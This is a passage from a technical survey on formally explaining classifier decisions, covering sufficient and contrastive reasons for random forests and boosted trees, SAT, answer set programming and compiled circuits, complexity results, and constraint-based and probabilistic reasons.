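SAT solvers are designed to find one solution, but some users may want all of them or have preferences about which features appear. Takemura, Otani and Inoue (2026) address this in *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming*. In answer set programming, one writes rules that describe a valid solution, and a solver lists the solutions. Their program describes the trees as facts and adds a few rules for following the branches and counting the votes. Only a few lines need to change to compute a different kind of explanation.

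They compared their programs with PyXAI, a SAT-based library, on 20 datasets. The forests had 100 trees, each with a depth of at most 6. The table shows how often each approach finished within 100 seconds.

| Task | PyXAI | Answer set programming |
|---|---|---|
| One sufficient reason | 100% | 57.7% |
| One majoritary reason | 100% | 98.7% |
| All majoritary reasons | 0.4% | 6.4% |
| One contrastive explanation | 60.8% | 100% |
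| All contrastive explanations | 42.6% | 6.4% |

PyXAI is clearly better than answer set programming for finding one sufficient reason. Answer set programming needs two separate systems, one to describe how the decision could change and another to extract a minimal unsatisfiable subset. It also replaces general rules with all their concrete cases before searching, which can use up the memory.

Answer set programming did better at listing all majoritary reasons, but it still failed on more than 93% of instances. Where it succeeded, the lists were far too long for a person to read, averaging about 48,000 reasons per decision on the "breast" dataset and 128,000 on "titanic". These averages exclude instances on which the solver ran out of time, which may have even more reasons.

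The program also treats the tests in the trees as unrelated yes-or-no features, so its reasons can contain redundant conditions. One majoritary reason in the paper's appendix is "x₁ ≤ 2, x₂ ≤ 3 and x₁ ≤ 3", in which the last condition follows from the first. Izza and Marques-Silva avoid this problem because their constraints link all the tests of a feature to the same set of intervals.

### Why SAT encodings don't give complete reasons

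To compute the complete reason for a decision, we need a formula whose only variables are the features, but SAT encodings of forests also contain other variables.

Suppose we encode the heart-disease forest with the variables a₁, a₂ and a₃ for the three trees' votes. The formula defines a₁ as true exactly when the patient has blocked arteries and chest pain, defines a₂ and a₃ in the same way for the other two trees, and requires at least two of the three variables to be true. The forest votes yes for the patient described above. But setting a₁ to false makes the formula false, although nothing about the patient has changed.

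A SAT solver can handle the extra variables because it assigns values to them along with the features. But the algorithm for the complete reason searches for conditions that make the formula true whatever values the other variables take. No set of the patient's values can do that as long as a₁ can take the wrong value.

Removing the extra variables would make the formula impractically large. SAT solvers need a formula in conjunctive normal form, a list of conditions called clauses that must all hold. Without the extra variables, stating that at least 50 of 99 trees vote yes would take about 5 × 10²⁸ clauses, one for every group of 50 trees. Each clause would require at least one yes vote from its group.

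### Counting votes with a sorting network

Ji and Darwiche solve this problem with a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparators that puts any list of values in order. Each comparator takes two values and outputs the larger one first. If the two values a and b can only be 0 or 1, the larger is "a or b" and the smaller is "a and b", so the whole network can be built from "or" and "and".

After the network has sorted the votes from largest to smallest, the second output is 1 exactly when at least two trees vote yes. For three trees with the votes T₁, T₂ and T₃, this output is

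((T₁ ∨ T₂) ∧ T₃) ∨ (T₁ ∧ T₂)

We can now replace each vote with the formula for its tree, which gives a circuit for the forest's decision whose only inputs are features. For example, T₁ becomes "blocked arteries and chest pain". The circuit stays small because each comparator reuses the results of earlier ones. For n trees, the number of comparators grows roughly as n log² n.

With more than two classes, the number of votes for one class doesn't determine the winner. Ji and Darwiche give an example with ten trees. If the votes are 4, 3 and 3, the first class wins, but if they are 4, 1 and 5, the third class does. The circuit therefore has to compare the classes in pairs. With n trees, class i has at least as many votes as class j exactly when

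(trees that vote for i) + (trees that don't vote for j) ≥ n

In the first case, comparing the first class with the third gives 4 + 7 = 11, which is at least 10. In the second case it gives 4 + 5 = 9, which is too low. The program sorts these 20 statements (ten of each kind) and takes the tenth output, which is true when at least ten of the statements are true. It repeats this for every rival class and joins the results with "and". Instances with a tie belong to both classes, but fewer than 1% of the instances in the experiments had one.

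Ji and Darwiche built such circuits for forests of 15 to 100 trees on 19 datasets. All the trees had a depth of at most 4. Building the circuits for all the classes of a forest took at most 7.11 seconds. They compared the circuits with decision diagrams that an earlier study had built for forests of the same size:

| Dataset | Trees | Circuit nodes | Time (seconds) | Diagram nodes | Time (seconds) |
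|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| threeOf9 | 100 | 4,680 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.12 |
| iris | 100 | 25,125 | 2.05 | 1,802 | 2.58 |
| ecoli | 100 | 83,106 | 7.11 | 1,109,022 | 3,296.77 |
| waveform-21 | 15 | 2,202 | 0.08 | 33,892,041 | 593.29 |

The times for the diagrams come from the earlier study, so they aren't directly comparable, but differences this large can't be due to the computer alone. The diagrams were smaller on four simple datasets, including the first two in the table. A diagram can merge parts of the forest that have the same effect, while the sorting network keeps every tree.

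### From circuits to complete reasons

These circuits still don't give the complete reason in linear time. That would be possible if the two sides of each "or" shared no features, but many trees in a forest test the same features. In the heart-disease forest, both T₁ and T₃ depend on blocked arteries and chest pain.

Ji and Darwiche therefore turn each tree into a decision graph that ends in true or false. They use the same sorting network, but each comparator now combines two graphs into one for their "or" and one for their "and". As it combines them, the program tracks which values are still possible on each path. For example, if the weight must be above 75 on a path and another tree tests whether it is above 60, the program removes the "no" branch.

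In the resulting graphs, a path can test a feature more than once, but only for values that are still possible. This property is enough to compute the complete reason and the general reason for any decision in time proportional to the size of the graphs. When there are several classes, the formula for a class can remain a conjunction of graphs, one for each competing class.

This takes much more computation than it does for the plain circuits, and Ji and Darwiche have no useful bound on how much. They could compile forests of at least 50 trees for 12 of the 19 datasets. For the other seven, they used forests of 9 to 32 trees. The table gives averages for each class's formula on six of the datasets.

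| Dataset | Features | Trees | Nodes, plain circuit | Nodes, tractable graphs | Time for the graphs (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 100 | 8,851 | 119 | 4 |
| shuttle | 9 | 50 | 9,987 | 29,637 | 126 |
| ann-thyroid | 21 | 100 | 9,407 | 293,176 | 2,228 |
| wine-recog | 13 | 25 | 1,576 | 2,560,011 | 3,155 |
| waveform-21 | 21 | 9 | 551 | 341,053 | 156 |
| ionosphere | 34 | 16 | 288 | 581,795 | 455 |

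So the number of trees is a poor guide to how hard a forest is to compile. A forest of 100 trees with four features compiled in seconds, while one of 25 trees with 13 features took almost an hour per class. The SAT method is the better choice for explaining one decision by a large forest. Compilation is worthwhile when one needs all the reasons for a decision or wants to explain many decisions by the same forest.

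### How many reasons a decision has

Once the forests were compiled, Ji and Darwiche listed all the sufficient reasons for up to 100 test instances per dataset. On 13 of the 19 datasets, a decision had fewer than ten reasons on average, and listing them took less than 0.04 seconds. Every decision on the iris dataset had exactly one sufficient reason.

Three datasets averaged far more reasons: 122 for twonorm, 132 for ring and 761 for ionosphere, which has the most features. Listing all the reasons for one ionosphere decision took 77 seconds on average, even though the forest had only 16 trees. A method that returns a single reason would not show how many others there are.

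There were similar numbers of necessary reasons, with an average of 778 on ionosphere, but listing them took only 2.9 seconds.

### How many features must change

The complete reason can also be used to compute the robustness of a decision. This equals the length of the shortest necessary reason, and it can be found without listing any reasons. The algorithm works upwards through the complete reason, which must be in a form where the two sides of each "or" share no features:

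- A single value has a robustness of 1.
- For an "and", the robustness is the smaller of the two sides' values, because it is enough to violate one side.
- For an "or", it is the sum of the two values, because both sides have to fail.

In the earlier example X ∧ (Y ∨ Z), X has a robustness of 1 and the "or" has a robustness of 2, so the whole formula has a robustness of 1, meaning that changing X is enough to change the decision.

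The average robustness ranged from 1.00 on iris, banknote and ecoli to 1.90 on mofn-3-7-10, so most decisions could be reversed by changing a single feature. The average of 1.73 on ionosphere is consistent with the large number of reasons there, since a decision with hundreds of sufficient reasons can still change if one feature belongs to all of them.

However, these numbers measure how many features change, not how far they change. Raising a flower's petal length from 1 to 6 centimetres counts as one change, just like raising it by a millimetre. Low robustness therefore shows that one wrong entry could affect the decisions if the error were large enough, but not that small measurement errors would.

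Ji and Darwiche also used the general reason to compute every change of this minimum size that would reverse a decision. On 17 of the 19 datasets, fewer than ten general necessary reasons per decision described all such changes.

A user may also want to know what would lead to one particular class, such as a different species of iris. To find out, the program compiles the target class's formula into a single graph and computes the complete reason for not being in that class. On the seven datasets where Ji and Darwiche tested this, the extra compilation took 0.1 to 125 seconds per class.

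### Weighted votes and boosted trees

The methods described so far assume that each tree has one vote. In scikit-learn's forests, a tree that gives one class a probability near 1 counts for more than a tree that gives the classes similar probabilities. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, cover weighted votes by giving every leaf a class and a weight. The class with the largest total weight wins. A majority vote is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

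The same description fits boosted trees, another widely used ensemble. The trees in a random forest are trained independently, but boosted trees are trained in sequence, each meant to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Each boosted tree belongs to one class and adds a positive or negative number to that class's score.

Izza and colleagues give an example with two trees for each of three iris species. A flower with a petal length of 1.4 gets a score of 0.723 for setosa, −0.404 for versicolor and −0.416 for virginica, so the model predicts setosa. To test whether the petal length is sufficient, we fix it and let the other features vary. The scores for setosa and virginica stay the same, because a flower with this petal length never reaches a test of another feature in their trees. The score for versicolor can rise to at most 0.641, which is still below setosa's 0.723. The petal length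 is therefore a sufficient reason, and it is the only one for this flower.

For larger models, a solver has to do this comparison. It can't simply count votes, because a few large weights may outweigh many small ones. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, 2022) uses a MaxSAT solver to find how far a rival class's total can exceed the predicted class's. If no rival's total can exceed it, the fixed values are sufficient. This method was at least as fast as earlier exact methods, and Izza and colleagues later extended it to forests with weighted votes. With two classes, a boosted model can use a single sum whose sign gives the decision, and *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) encodes this sum for a solver with linear arithmetic.

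Boosted trees also have a counterpart to majoritary reasons, called tree-specific reasons. When some values are fixed, each tree has a worst number it can still contribute. If the sum of these numbers still favours the decision, the fixed values are sufficient. This method is quick because it considers each tree separately, but it can keep superfluous values for the same reason as before.

Suppose one tree contributes +2 if x is true and −1 if it is false, and another does the reverse. The sum is always +1, so the decision is always yes and no feature value is needed to guarantee it. A tree-specific reason still has to include x, because the two trees' worst contributions add up to −2, even though they can't occur together. PyXAI found a tree-specific reason for every instance that Takemura and colleagues tested, while answer set programming found one for only 20.8%.

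## How hard is the computation, and which decisions does it cover?

Explaining one naive Bayes decision takes little more than sorting a few numbers, while the proofs needed to explain a decision of a large neural network can take hours. Complexity theory studies how running time must grow with the size of the problem in the worst case, whatever the algorithm, so it helps to show how much of this gap better algorithms could close.

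The difficulty depends on both the task and the model. For a decision tree, it is easy to check whether a set of values is sufficient and to find one minimal reason, but hard to find a smallest reason.

### Four classes of difficulty

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Can the decision change while these values stay fixed?" is in NP because one input with the same fixed values and a different decision proves that the answer is "yes".

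For questions in coNP, every "no" answer has a short proof. "Is this set of values sufficient?" is in coNP because a single counterexample proves that the set isn't sufficient. A "yes" answer may have no short proof.

The class D^P contains questions that combine one question from NP with one from coNP. An example is "Is this set of values a minimal reason?" The coNP question is whether the set is sufficient. The NP question is whether it stops being sufficient whenever we drop one of its values, which can be shown with one counterexample for each value.

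Deciding whether a sufficient set of at most k values exists is harder still, because even checking a proposed set is a coNP question. Such problems make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. They would be in NP if we had a solver that answered every NP question instantly.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe that no complete problem for any of these four classes has a polynomial-time algorithm, and that Σ₂ᵖ is harder than NP.

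*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) used these classes to test the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks. The table combines its results with later ones for forests.

| Model | Is this set sufficient? | Finding one minimal reason | Is there a reason with at most k values? |
|---|---|---|---|
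| Naive Bayes or a single neuron | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Random forest | coNP-complete | one coNP question per feature; recognising a minimal reason is D^P-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | as for forests | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The results support the common belief, but they don't settle whether trees or linear models are simpler. A smallest reason is easy to find for a single neuron and hard to find for a tree. Counting how many of the inputs that share certain values get a yes is easy for a tree, but for a neuron it is as hard as counting the solutions of a knapsack problem.

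Finding a smallest reason is hard for decision trees, and therefore also for decision diagrams that may test the features in a different order on each path. Compiling a model into such a diagram makes it easy to find a minimal reason, but not necessarily a smallest one.

The hardness results for networks hold even with a few layers. To compare shallow and deep networks, Barceló and colleagues used a finer classification of difficulty and studied the problem of finding the smallest change to an input that reverses a decision. Under a plausible but unproved assumption, this problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six, if the weights have few digits.

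### Turning a formula into a forest

Izza and Marques-Silva proved that recognising a minimal reason for a forest's decision is D^P-complete. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be D^P-complete, which is to recognise a prime implicant of a formula that consists of terms joined by "or". They show how to turn any such formula into a forest that makes the same decisions. For a formula with n terms, the construction has two steps:

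1. For each term, build a tree that votes yes exactly when the term is true. The tree tests the term's literals one after another and votes no as soon as one of them fails, so it has only as many tests as the term has literals.
2. Add n − 1 trees that test nothing and always vote yes.

The forest has 2n − 1 trees, so it needs n yes votes to output yes. The trees from the second step supply n − 1 of these. If any term is true, its tree adds the missing vote and the forest outputs yes; otherwise it outputs no.

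For example, the university's admissions formula is WG ∨ WFE ∨ FEG, which gives one tree for each of the three terms and two trees that always vote yes. Someone with only work experience and a good GPA gets three of the five votes, one from the tree for WG and two from the trees that always vote yes, and is admitted. Someone with only work experience and a first application gets only the two automatic votes and is rejected.

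The forest and the formula have the same prime implicants, so a fast algorithm for recognising minimal reasons for forests would also recognise prime implicants of any formula of this kind. We could then use it to solve every problem in D^P quickly.

Finding a single reason is hard as well, because it would settle whether the original formula is always true, which is a coNP-complete question.

The construction also shows why the majoritary reasons of Audemard and colleagues are much easier to compute. A majoritary reason has to guarantee the votes of a fixed majority of trees, so in this forest it has to contain a whole term. For the earlier formula (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z), this rules out the sufficient reason XY, and finding sets like XY is the hard part of the problem.

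Training is unlikely to produce a forest in which almost half the trees ignore the input. The proof shows only that some forests are hard to explain, and the SAT method usually took less than a second for trained forests of 100 trees.

### A gap in an earlier proof

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that finding a smallest reason for a forest's decision is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Audemard and colleagues had published an earlier proof, but it had a gap.

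The earlier proof starts from the problem of finding the smallest contradictory group in a list of clauses that cannot all be true. It gives each clause a switch and builds a forest that outputs yes if some clause is switched on but false. The switches in a smallest reason were supposed to identify the smallest contradictory group. But a reason can also fix the variables in the clauses. If one clause is "not x", turning on its switch and setting x to true guarantees a yes. This reason has only two values, even if no two clauses contradict each other.

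Bassan and colleagues avoid the gap by starting instead from the problem of finding the shortest implicant contained in a given term of a formula. Their proof shows that the original result was correct, and it also covers ensembles of linear models.

### Few deep trees or many small ones

The same paper studies what makes an ensemble hard to explain. Making the trees smaller doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. If every term of a formula has three literals, the construction above gives trees with at most three tests each, and checking sufficiency is still coNP-complete.

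Reducing the number of trees helps. With three trees of 20 leaves each, there are only 8,000 ways to choose one leaf per tree, and a program can check them all. For any fixed number of trees, a program can check sufficiency or find a minimal reason in polynomial time. Finding a smallest reason remains hard, because it is hard even for a single tree.

Checking sufficiency becomes hard for an ensemble of even two linear models. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Suppose one model outputs yes if the chosen numbers add up to more than 100, the other outputs yes if they add up to less than 100, and the ensemble outputs yes if either model does. The ensemble then outputs no only if the total is exactly 100, so checking whether it always outputs yes requires solving the subset-sum problem.

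Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally preferable to many shallow ones. This is sound advice for very small ensembles, but a forest of 100 trees has far too many leaf combinations for the bound to be useful, and a solver's speed in practice matters more.

### One answer or many

The complexity classes also help explain the trade-off between solvers and compilation. A solver looks for one input that meets certain conditions, which is a problem in NP. Other problems require counting inputs, and Shi and colleagues place these in PP, a larger class whose typical problem is deciding whether most inputs satisfy a formula.

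For example, a solver can search for a change to three pixels that would reverse the decision about one image, but computing the average robustness over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images is a counting problem. Shi and colleagues could solve it because they had compiled their networks into circuits. They compared two networks, and reversing the decision about the most robust image took 27 pixel changes in the first and 13 in the second. On real test images, the average robustness was 4.47 for the first and 2.61 for the second, so the first network was still more robust, but by a smaller margin than over all possible images.

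A compiled circuit can also show which inputs never affect the decision. In another network, the decision didn't depend on a block of pixels near the middle of the image, because the circuit didn't use the only filter that read them.

Forests involve the same trade-off. Ji and Darwiche write that solvers can handle forests with more trees, but usually compute one explanation at a time. Building a plain circuit is fast even for 1,000 trees, taking at most 324 seconds in their tests, but making it tractable takes far more computation.

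On the ann-thyroid dataset, compiling a forest of 100 trees into tractable graphs took about 6,700 seconds for all three classes. Listing all the reasons for a decision then took 0.03 seconds. Izza and Marques-Silva's SAT method took 0.13 seconds to find one reason on the same dataset, so it could explain about 50,000 decisions in the time the compilation took. This comparison is rough because the forests and computers were different, but the gap is large enough that the SAT method is clearly the better choice for anyone who needs only one reason per decision.

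### Does the proof describe the deployed model?

A proof of sufficiency applies to the formula or constraints that a researcher has written down, which can differ from the program that runs the model. The formula may describe a simplified version of the model, or the program may round numbers differently.

Barceló and colleagues assume that all weights are fractions and that the network calculates with them exactly. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation to fit. On most computers, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. Such errors are tiny, but they can change a decision when two classes have almost the same score.

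Solvers don't reproduce this rounding. SMT solvers usually calculate with exact fractions, while MILP solvers use their own floating-point arithmetic and allow small violations of the constraints. One safeguard is to require the predicted class to win by more than the largest possible rounding error.

| Decision | What the guarantee covers | Does the arithmetic match? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of a forest, any number of classes | the deployed forest, if it breaks ties in the same way | yes, because the votes are whole numbers |
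| Classifier with a changed threshold | the deployed model, if the reasons are recomputed | except very close to the threshold |
| Forest that averages probabilities | the deployed forest, if the constraints include the probabilities | except very close to a tie |
| ReLU network | the deployed network | except very close to a tie |
| Numerical prediction | the deployed model, within a chosen tolerance | except at the edge of the tolerance |
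| Network whose hidden activations were replaced by steps | a modified copy | except when a unit's total is very close to zero |
| Network with rounded weights | a modified copy | yes, if the weights are whole numbers |

### Ties between classes

The definition of a sufficient reason works for any number of classes, since it requires only that the class stay the same. But when trees vote, two classes can tie, and the proof has to use the same rule as the forest. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* gives a tie to whichever class comes first in a fixed order. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) builds such a rule into its constraints. With M trees, the predicted class beats a rival if

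(trees that vote for the predicted class) + (trees that don't vote for the rival) + b ≥ M + 1

where b is 1 if the predicted class would win a tie with this rival, and 0 otherwise. If ten trees give four votes to each of the two classes and two votes to a third, the left side is 4 + 6 + b. The predicted class wins only if b is 1.

The circuits of Ji and Darwiche assign a tied instance to every class with the most votes. A reason computed from these circuits guarantees that no other class gets more votes, but the deployed forest might still predict another class when there is a tie, which is rare.

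### Changing the threshold

The threshold is part of the decision function. Darwiche gives the example of a naive Bayes classifier that reports a pregnancy only if its probability is at least 0.90. A university might also want a higher threshold to be more selective.

If our admissions classifier required a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.50, it would reject two of the applicants it now admits: the one with everything except a good GPA (0.5642) and the one with everything except work experience (0.6105). It would still admit the other four, who are exactly the applicants with both work experience and a good GPA. For the applicant with four positive values, WFE and FEG would no longer be sufficient, which leaves WG as the only reason.

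Smaller changes to the threshold may have no effect. Any threshold above 0.2933 and up to 0.5642 gives the same sixteen decisions and the same reasons. Lowering the threshold never invalidates a reason that guarantees admission, although the reason may then contain more values than it needs.

With a solver, a new threshold changes a single constraint. A compiled diagram has to be built again.

### Averaged probabilities

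In some forests, averaging the trees' probabilities, as scikit-learn does, gives the same decision as counting votes. Mueller (2017) explains in *Random forest prediction probability value is limited to a single decimal point*, a post on the scikit-learn mailing list, that if nothing limits the growth of the trees, every leaf gives one class a probability of 100%. The average is then the share of trees that vote for each class, so a proof about votes also covers the deployed forest, apart from ties.

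People often limit the depth of the trees, and then many leaves contain a mixture of classes. For two classes, we can treat each tree's output as a vote weighted by the difference between its two probabilities. In the introduction's example, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95 for "yes", the weights are 0.10 for "no", 0.10 for "no" and 0.90 for "yes", so "yes" wins, as it does when we average the probabilities. With more than two classes, each leaf has to contribute to the total of every class.

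Bassan and colleagues prove that the complexity classes are the same for averaging and weighted voting. But a program written for one rule can't be used for the other without changes. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026), which looks for the nearest input with a different decision, has to extend its MaxSAT constraints to handle averaged probabilities.

### Numerical predictions

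Some models predict a number, such as the price of a house. If a reason had to guarantee the exact number, it would often have to include every feature that has any effect. Bassan and colleagues suggest allowing a tolerance δ, so that a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values keeps the prediction within δ of the original, whatever values the other features take.

Suppose a model values a house at €300,000 and the tolerance δ is €10,000. The location and floor area might be a reason, if their values guarantee a prediction between €290,000 and €310,000. A larger δ usually allows shorter reasons but makes them less informative, so a reason for a numerical prediction means little unless δ is stated.

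### Networks with replaced activations

To compile networks for handwritten digits, Shi and colleagues trained them with sigmoid activations and then replaced the sigmoids with step functions. Replacing only the output unit's sigmoid would not change the network's decisions, because a sigmoid is at least 0.5 exactly when its input is at least zero, which is also when a step function outputs 1.

Replacing sigmoids with steps in the hidden layers can change decisions. Suppose a hidden unit has a total of 0.2, and the output unit doubles the hidden unit's output and subtracts 1.5. With a sigmoid, the hidden unit outputs about 0.55, so the output unit's total is about −0.4 and the decision is no. With a step, the hidden unit outputs 1, so the output unit's total is 0.5 and the decision is yes.

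The three white pixels therefore guarantee a classification of zero for the network with step activations. They might also guarantee it for the original network with sigmoids, but nobody has proved this.

Rounding the weights also creates a modified copy. Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons trained to distinguish 0s from 1s. Average accuracy was 98.6% with two digits of precision and about 97.8% with one. With five digits, the compiler ran out of memory for all ten neurons they tried. The high accuracy suggests that rounded weights are good enough for recognising digits, but it doesn't show that the copy and the original agree on every image, which a guarantee about the original would require.

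## Does a guarantee over every possible input ask too much?

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of values that the other features could take, including combinations that never occur. Suppose doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, and a classifier's decision depends on a patient taking A and not B. An ordinary sufficient reason has to include both facts, although the second follows from the first. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, use this example to show that reasons can be longer than necessary.

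The problem is worse for images. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* that an attacker can often change a classifier's decision by altering one small region. A sufficient reason has to fix at least one pixel in every region where this works, so it may cover much of the image even if the object is small.

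Researchers have tried to weaken the guarantee by excluding impossible inputs, allowing some exceptions, or considering only inputs close to the instance. Each approach can make reasons shorter but has a drawback.

### Excluding impossible inputs

Gorji and Rubin add a constraint, a condition that every real input satisfies. A reason is then a minimal set of the instance's values that guarantees the decision for every input that satisfies the constraint, regardless of how the classifier treats other inputs.

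The classifier rejects the first-time applicant with work experience because they failed the exam and have a poor GPA (¬E¬G). Failing the exam isn't enough alone, because the classifier admits people who failed it if they have work experience and a good GPA.

Now suppose that everyone who fails the exam also has a poor GPA. This rules out four of the sixteen applicants in the table, those who failed the exam but have a good GPA. The classifier rejects the other four who failed the exam, so ¬E alone is now a sufficient reason. The poor GPA alone still isn't one, because the classifier admits a first-time applicant with work experience who passed the exam, whatever their GPA.

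The constraint also affects contrastive explanations. Improving only the GPA would have reversed the rejection without the constraint, but that change produces an applicant the constraint rules out, so passing the exam is the only contrastive explanation left. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, consider this an important benefit, since a counterexample that can't occur is of little use.

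Every ordinary sufficient reason contains a reason under the constraint, because a set that guarantees the decision for all inputs also guarantees it for the inputs the constraint allows. For the applicant with four positive values, FEG shrinks to FG, because a good GPA now implies passing the exam. WG and WFE stay the same.

To compute these reasons, one replaces the formula for the decision with "if the constraint holds, the classifier makes this decision", as Choi and colleagues did for one-hot codes. Existing algorithms then work without changes. Joining the two parts with "and" instead would make reasons longer. For example, WG would become WEG, because someone with work experience, a good GPA and a failed exam would count as rejected.

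### Reasons that appear only with constraints

Gorji and Rubin tested their method on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries, using data on 6,945 patients. The tree's inputs include seven yes-or-no variables for age, one per age group, and the constraint is that exactly one of them is true.

For one patient in the first age group, the path through the tree has five conditions. The ordinary sufficient reason has four: the patient isn't in the sixth age group, isn't in the seventh, and has particular motor and pupil findings. With the constraint, there is also a three-condition reason: the patient is in the first age group and has the same two findings. The four-condition reason is longer but covers patients in five age groups instead of one. Gorji and Rubin keep both, since the choice depends on whether the user prefers brevity or generality.

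Their other example is a tree that predicts whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. On one board, X has filled the top row and O has the two bottom corners. The number of sufficient reasons depends on the constraint:

| Constraint | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| none | 8 |
| no square contains both an X and an O | 11 |
| X moves first and the players take turns | 46 |

One of the 46 reasons is that O has the bottom right corner, while the centre, middle right and bottom middle squares are empty. In a finished game, this implies that X won, even though none of these four squares holds an X. With three squares empty, O has made at most three moves, so three in a row for O would have to include the corner. Every line through that corner contains an empty square, so O can't have won. The game isn't a draw either, because the board isn't full.

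Constraints never make the shortest reason longer, but here they gave the reader almost six times as many reasons to consider.

### Where the constraints come from

Some constraints hold by construction, such as the rule that a patient belongs to exactly one age group. Others come from experts or from regulations, such as course prerequisites. Gorji and Rubin assume the constraints are known.

Yu and colleagues extract them from the training data. Their program treats each feature in turn as the class to predict and uses a MaxSAT solver to find short if-then rules that have no exceptions in the data. In a dataset about income, one such rule is "if the person is a husband, the person is married". The only ordinary reason for one man's predicted income consists of his education, marital status, occupation and relationship (husband), and the rule makes his marital status redundant.

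A rule without exceptions in the data may still be a coincidence. Yu and colleagues illustrate their method with six people from the dataset, and everyone in this sample with a master's degree is a wife. More data would remove this rule, but coincidences can survive in large datasets when a combination of values is rare. Their program therefore reports which rules it used for each explanation, so that a person can check them.

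A wrong constraint can make a reason badly misleading. If some people with a good GPA do fail the exam, then failing it (¬E) doesn't guarantee rejection. The classifier gives such a person a 0.9890 probability of admission if they also have work experience and are applying for the first time.

Realistic images are hard to describe with rules, but one can instead train a second model to detect unusual inputs, then ignore any counterexample it rejects. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that, for common types of model, finding reasons this way is at least as hard as explaining the detector. For example, if a classifier outputs 1 for one instance and 0 for every other input, a set of that instance's values is sufficient only if the detector rejects every other input that contains them. Whether the set is sufficient therefore depends only on the detector.

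The detector often has to be more complex than the classifier. Finding a smallest reason for a single neuron takes polynomial time, but the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the detector is a neural network. Detectors also make mistakes, and the guarantee doesn't cover realistic inputs that the detector wrongly rejects.

### Allowing some exceptions

Another approach is to require only that the decision usually stays the same. Wäldchen and colleagues call a set S of features δ-relevant for an instance x and a classifier f if

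Pr( f(y) = f(x) | y has the same values as x on S ) ≥ δ,

where the remaining features of y are random. Later papers call such a set a probabilistic or δ-sufficient reason. If δ = 1 and every combination of values has a positive probability, the set is sufficient in the ordinary sense.

Wäldchen and colleagues treat all combinations of the remaining values, called completions, as equally likely. For the applicant with four positive values, fixing only work experience leaves eight completions, and the classifier admits five of them. Fixing only the good GPA also gives five out of eight. The middle column below uses this uniform distribution. The last column weights each completion by its probability in the naive Bayes classifier, calculated from the error rates in the introduction.

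| Values held fixed | Completions admitted | Probability of admission, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 of 16 (38%) | 30% |
| E | 4 of 8 (50%) | 54% |
| F | 4 of 8 (50%) | 59% |
| G | 5 of 8 (63%) | 79% |
| W | 5 of 8 (63%) | 81% |
| W and F | 3 of 4 (75%) | 93% |
| W and G | 4 of 4 (100%) | 100% |

With δ = 0.80, work experience is a reason by itself under the weighted distribution but not under the uniform one. Readers therefore learn little from a probabilistic reason unless they know the distribution as well as δ.

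The weighted figures are closely related to an older idea, the same-decision probability, which is the probability that a decision based on incomplete information would stay the same if one learned the rest. Chen, Choi and Darwiche use it in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* to decide when to stop gathering information and what to find out next. If the university knows only that someone has work experience, the probability that the person belongs in the "admit" class is 80%, so the provisional decision is to admit. The same-decision probability is 81%, the chance that the classifier would still admit the person after seeing the other three features.

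Renooij (2018), in *Same-Decision Probability*, applied the measure to explaining Bayesian-network classifiers. But same-decision probability starts from a provisional decision, while a probabilistic reason starts from the decision about the complete instance. For the rejected applicant with work experience, the provisional decision based on work experience alone is admission, with a same-decision probability of 81%. As a reason for the actual rejection, work experience therefore reaches only 19%.

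Allowing even very rare exceptions can make a reason much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the model outputs yes if the total is at least 1,250. For an instance in which every feature is present, an ordinary reason must include the first feature and 250 others. With only the first feature fixed, the model still outputs yes for more than 99.9999% of completions, because a random completion has on average about 500 of the other 999 features and almost never fewer than 250.

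### Probabilistic reasons are harder to find

Checking a probabilistic reason requires counting counterexamples, rather than looking for just one as with an ordinary reason. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that deciding whether there is a δ-relevant set with at most k features is NP^PP-complete. This class combines a search over candidate sets with a counting problem for each candidate. Sampling can estimate the counts well enough for most purposes, but the search remains hard.

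Approximation doesn't help much in the worst case. A program can always return all d features, which is at most d times as many as necessary. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves that approximation is just as hard for single decision trees.

Most algorithms for ordinary reasons rely on the fact that adding values to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. This does not hold for probabilistic reasons. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat and a dog that a classifier labels "cat". Fixing the cat's pixels may make this label very likely, but fixing the dog's pixels as well can make it less likely.

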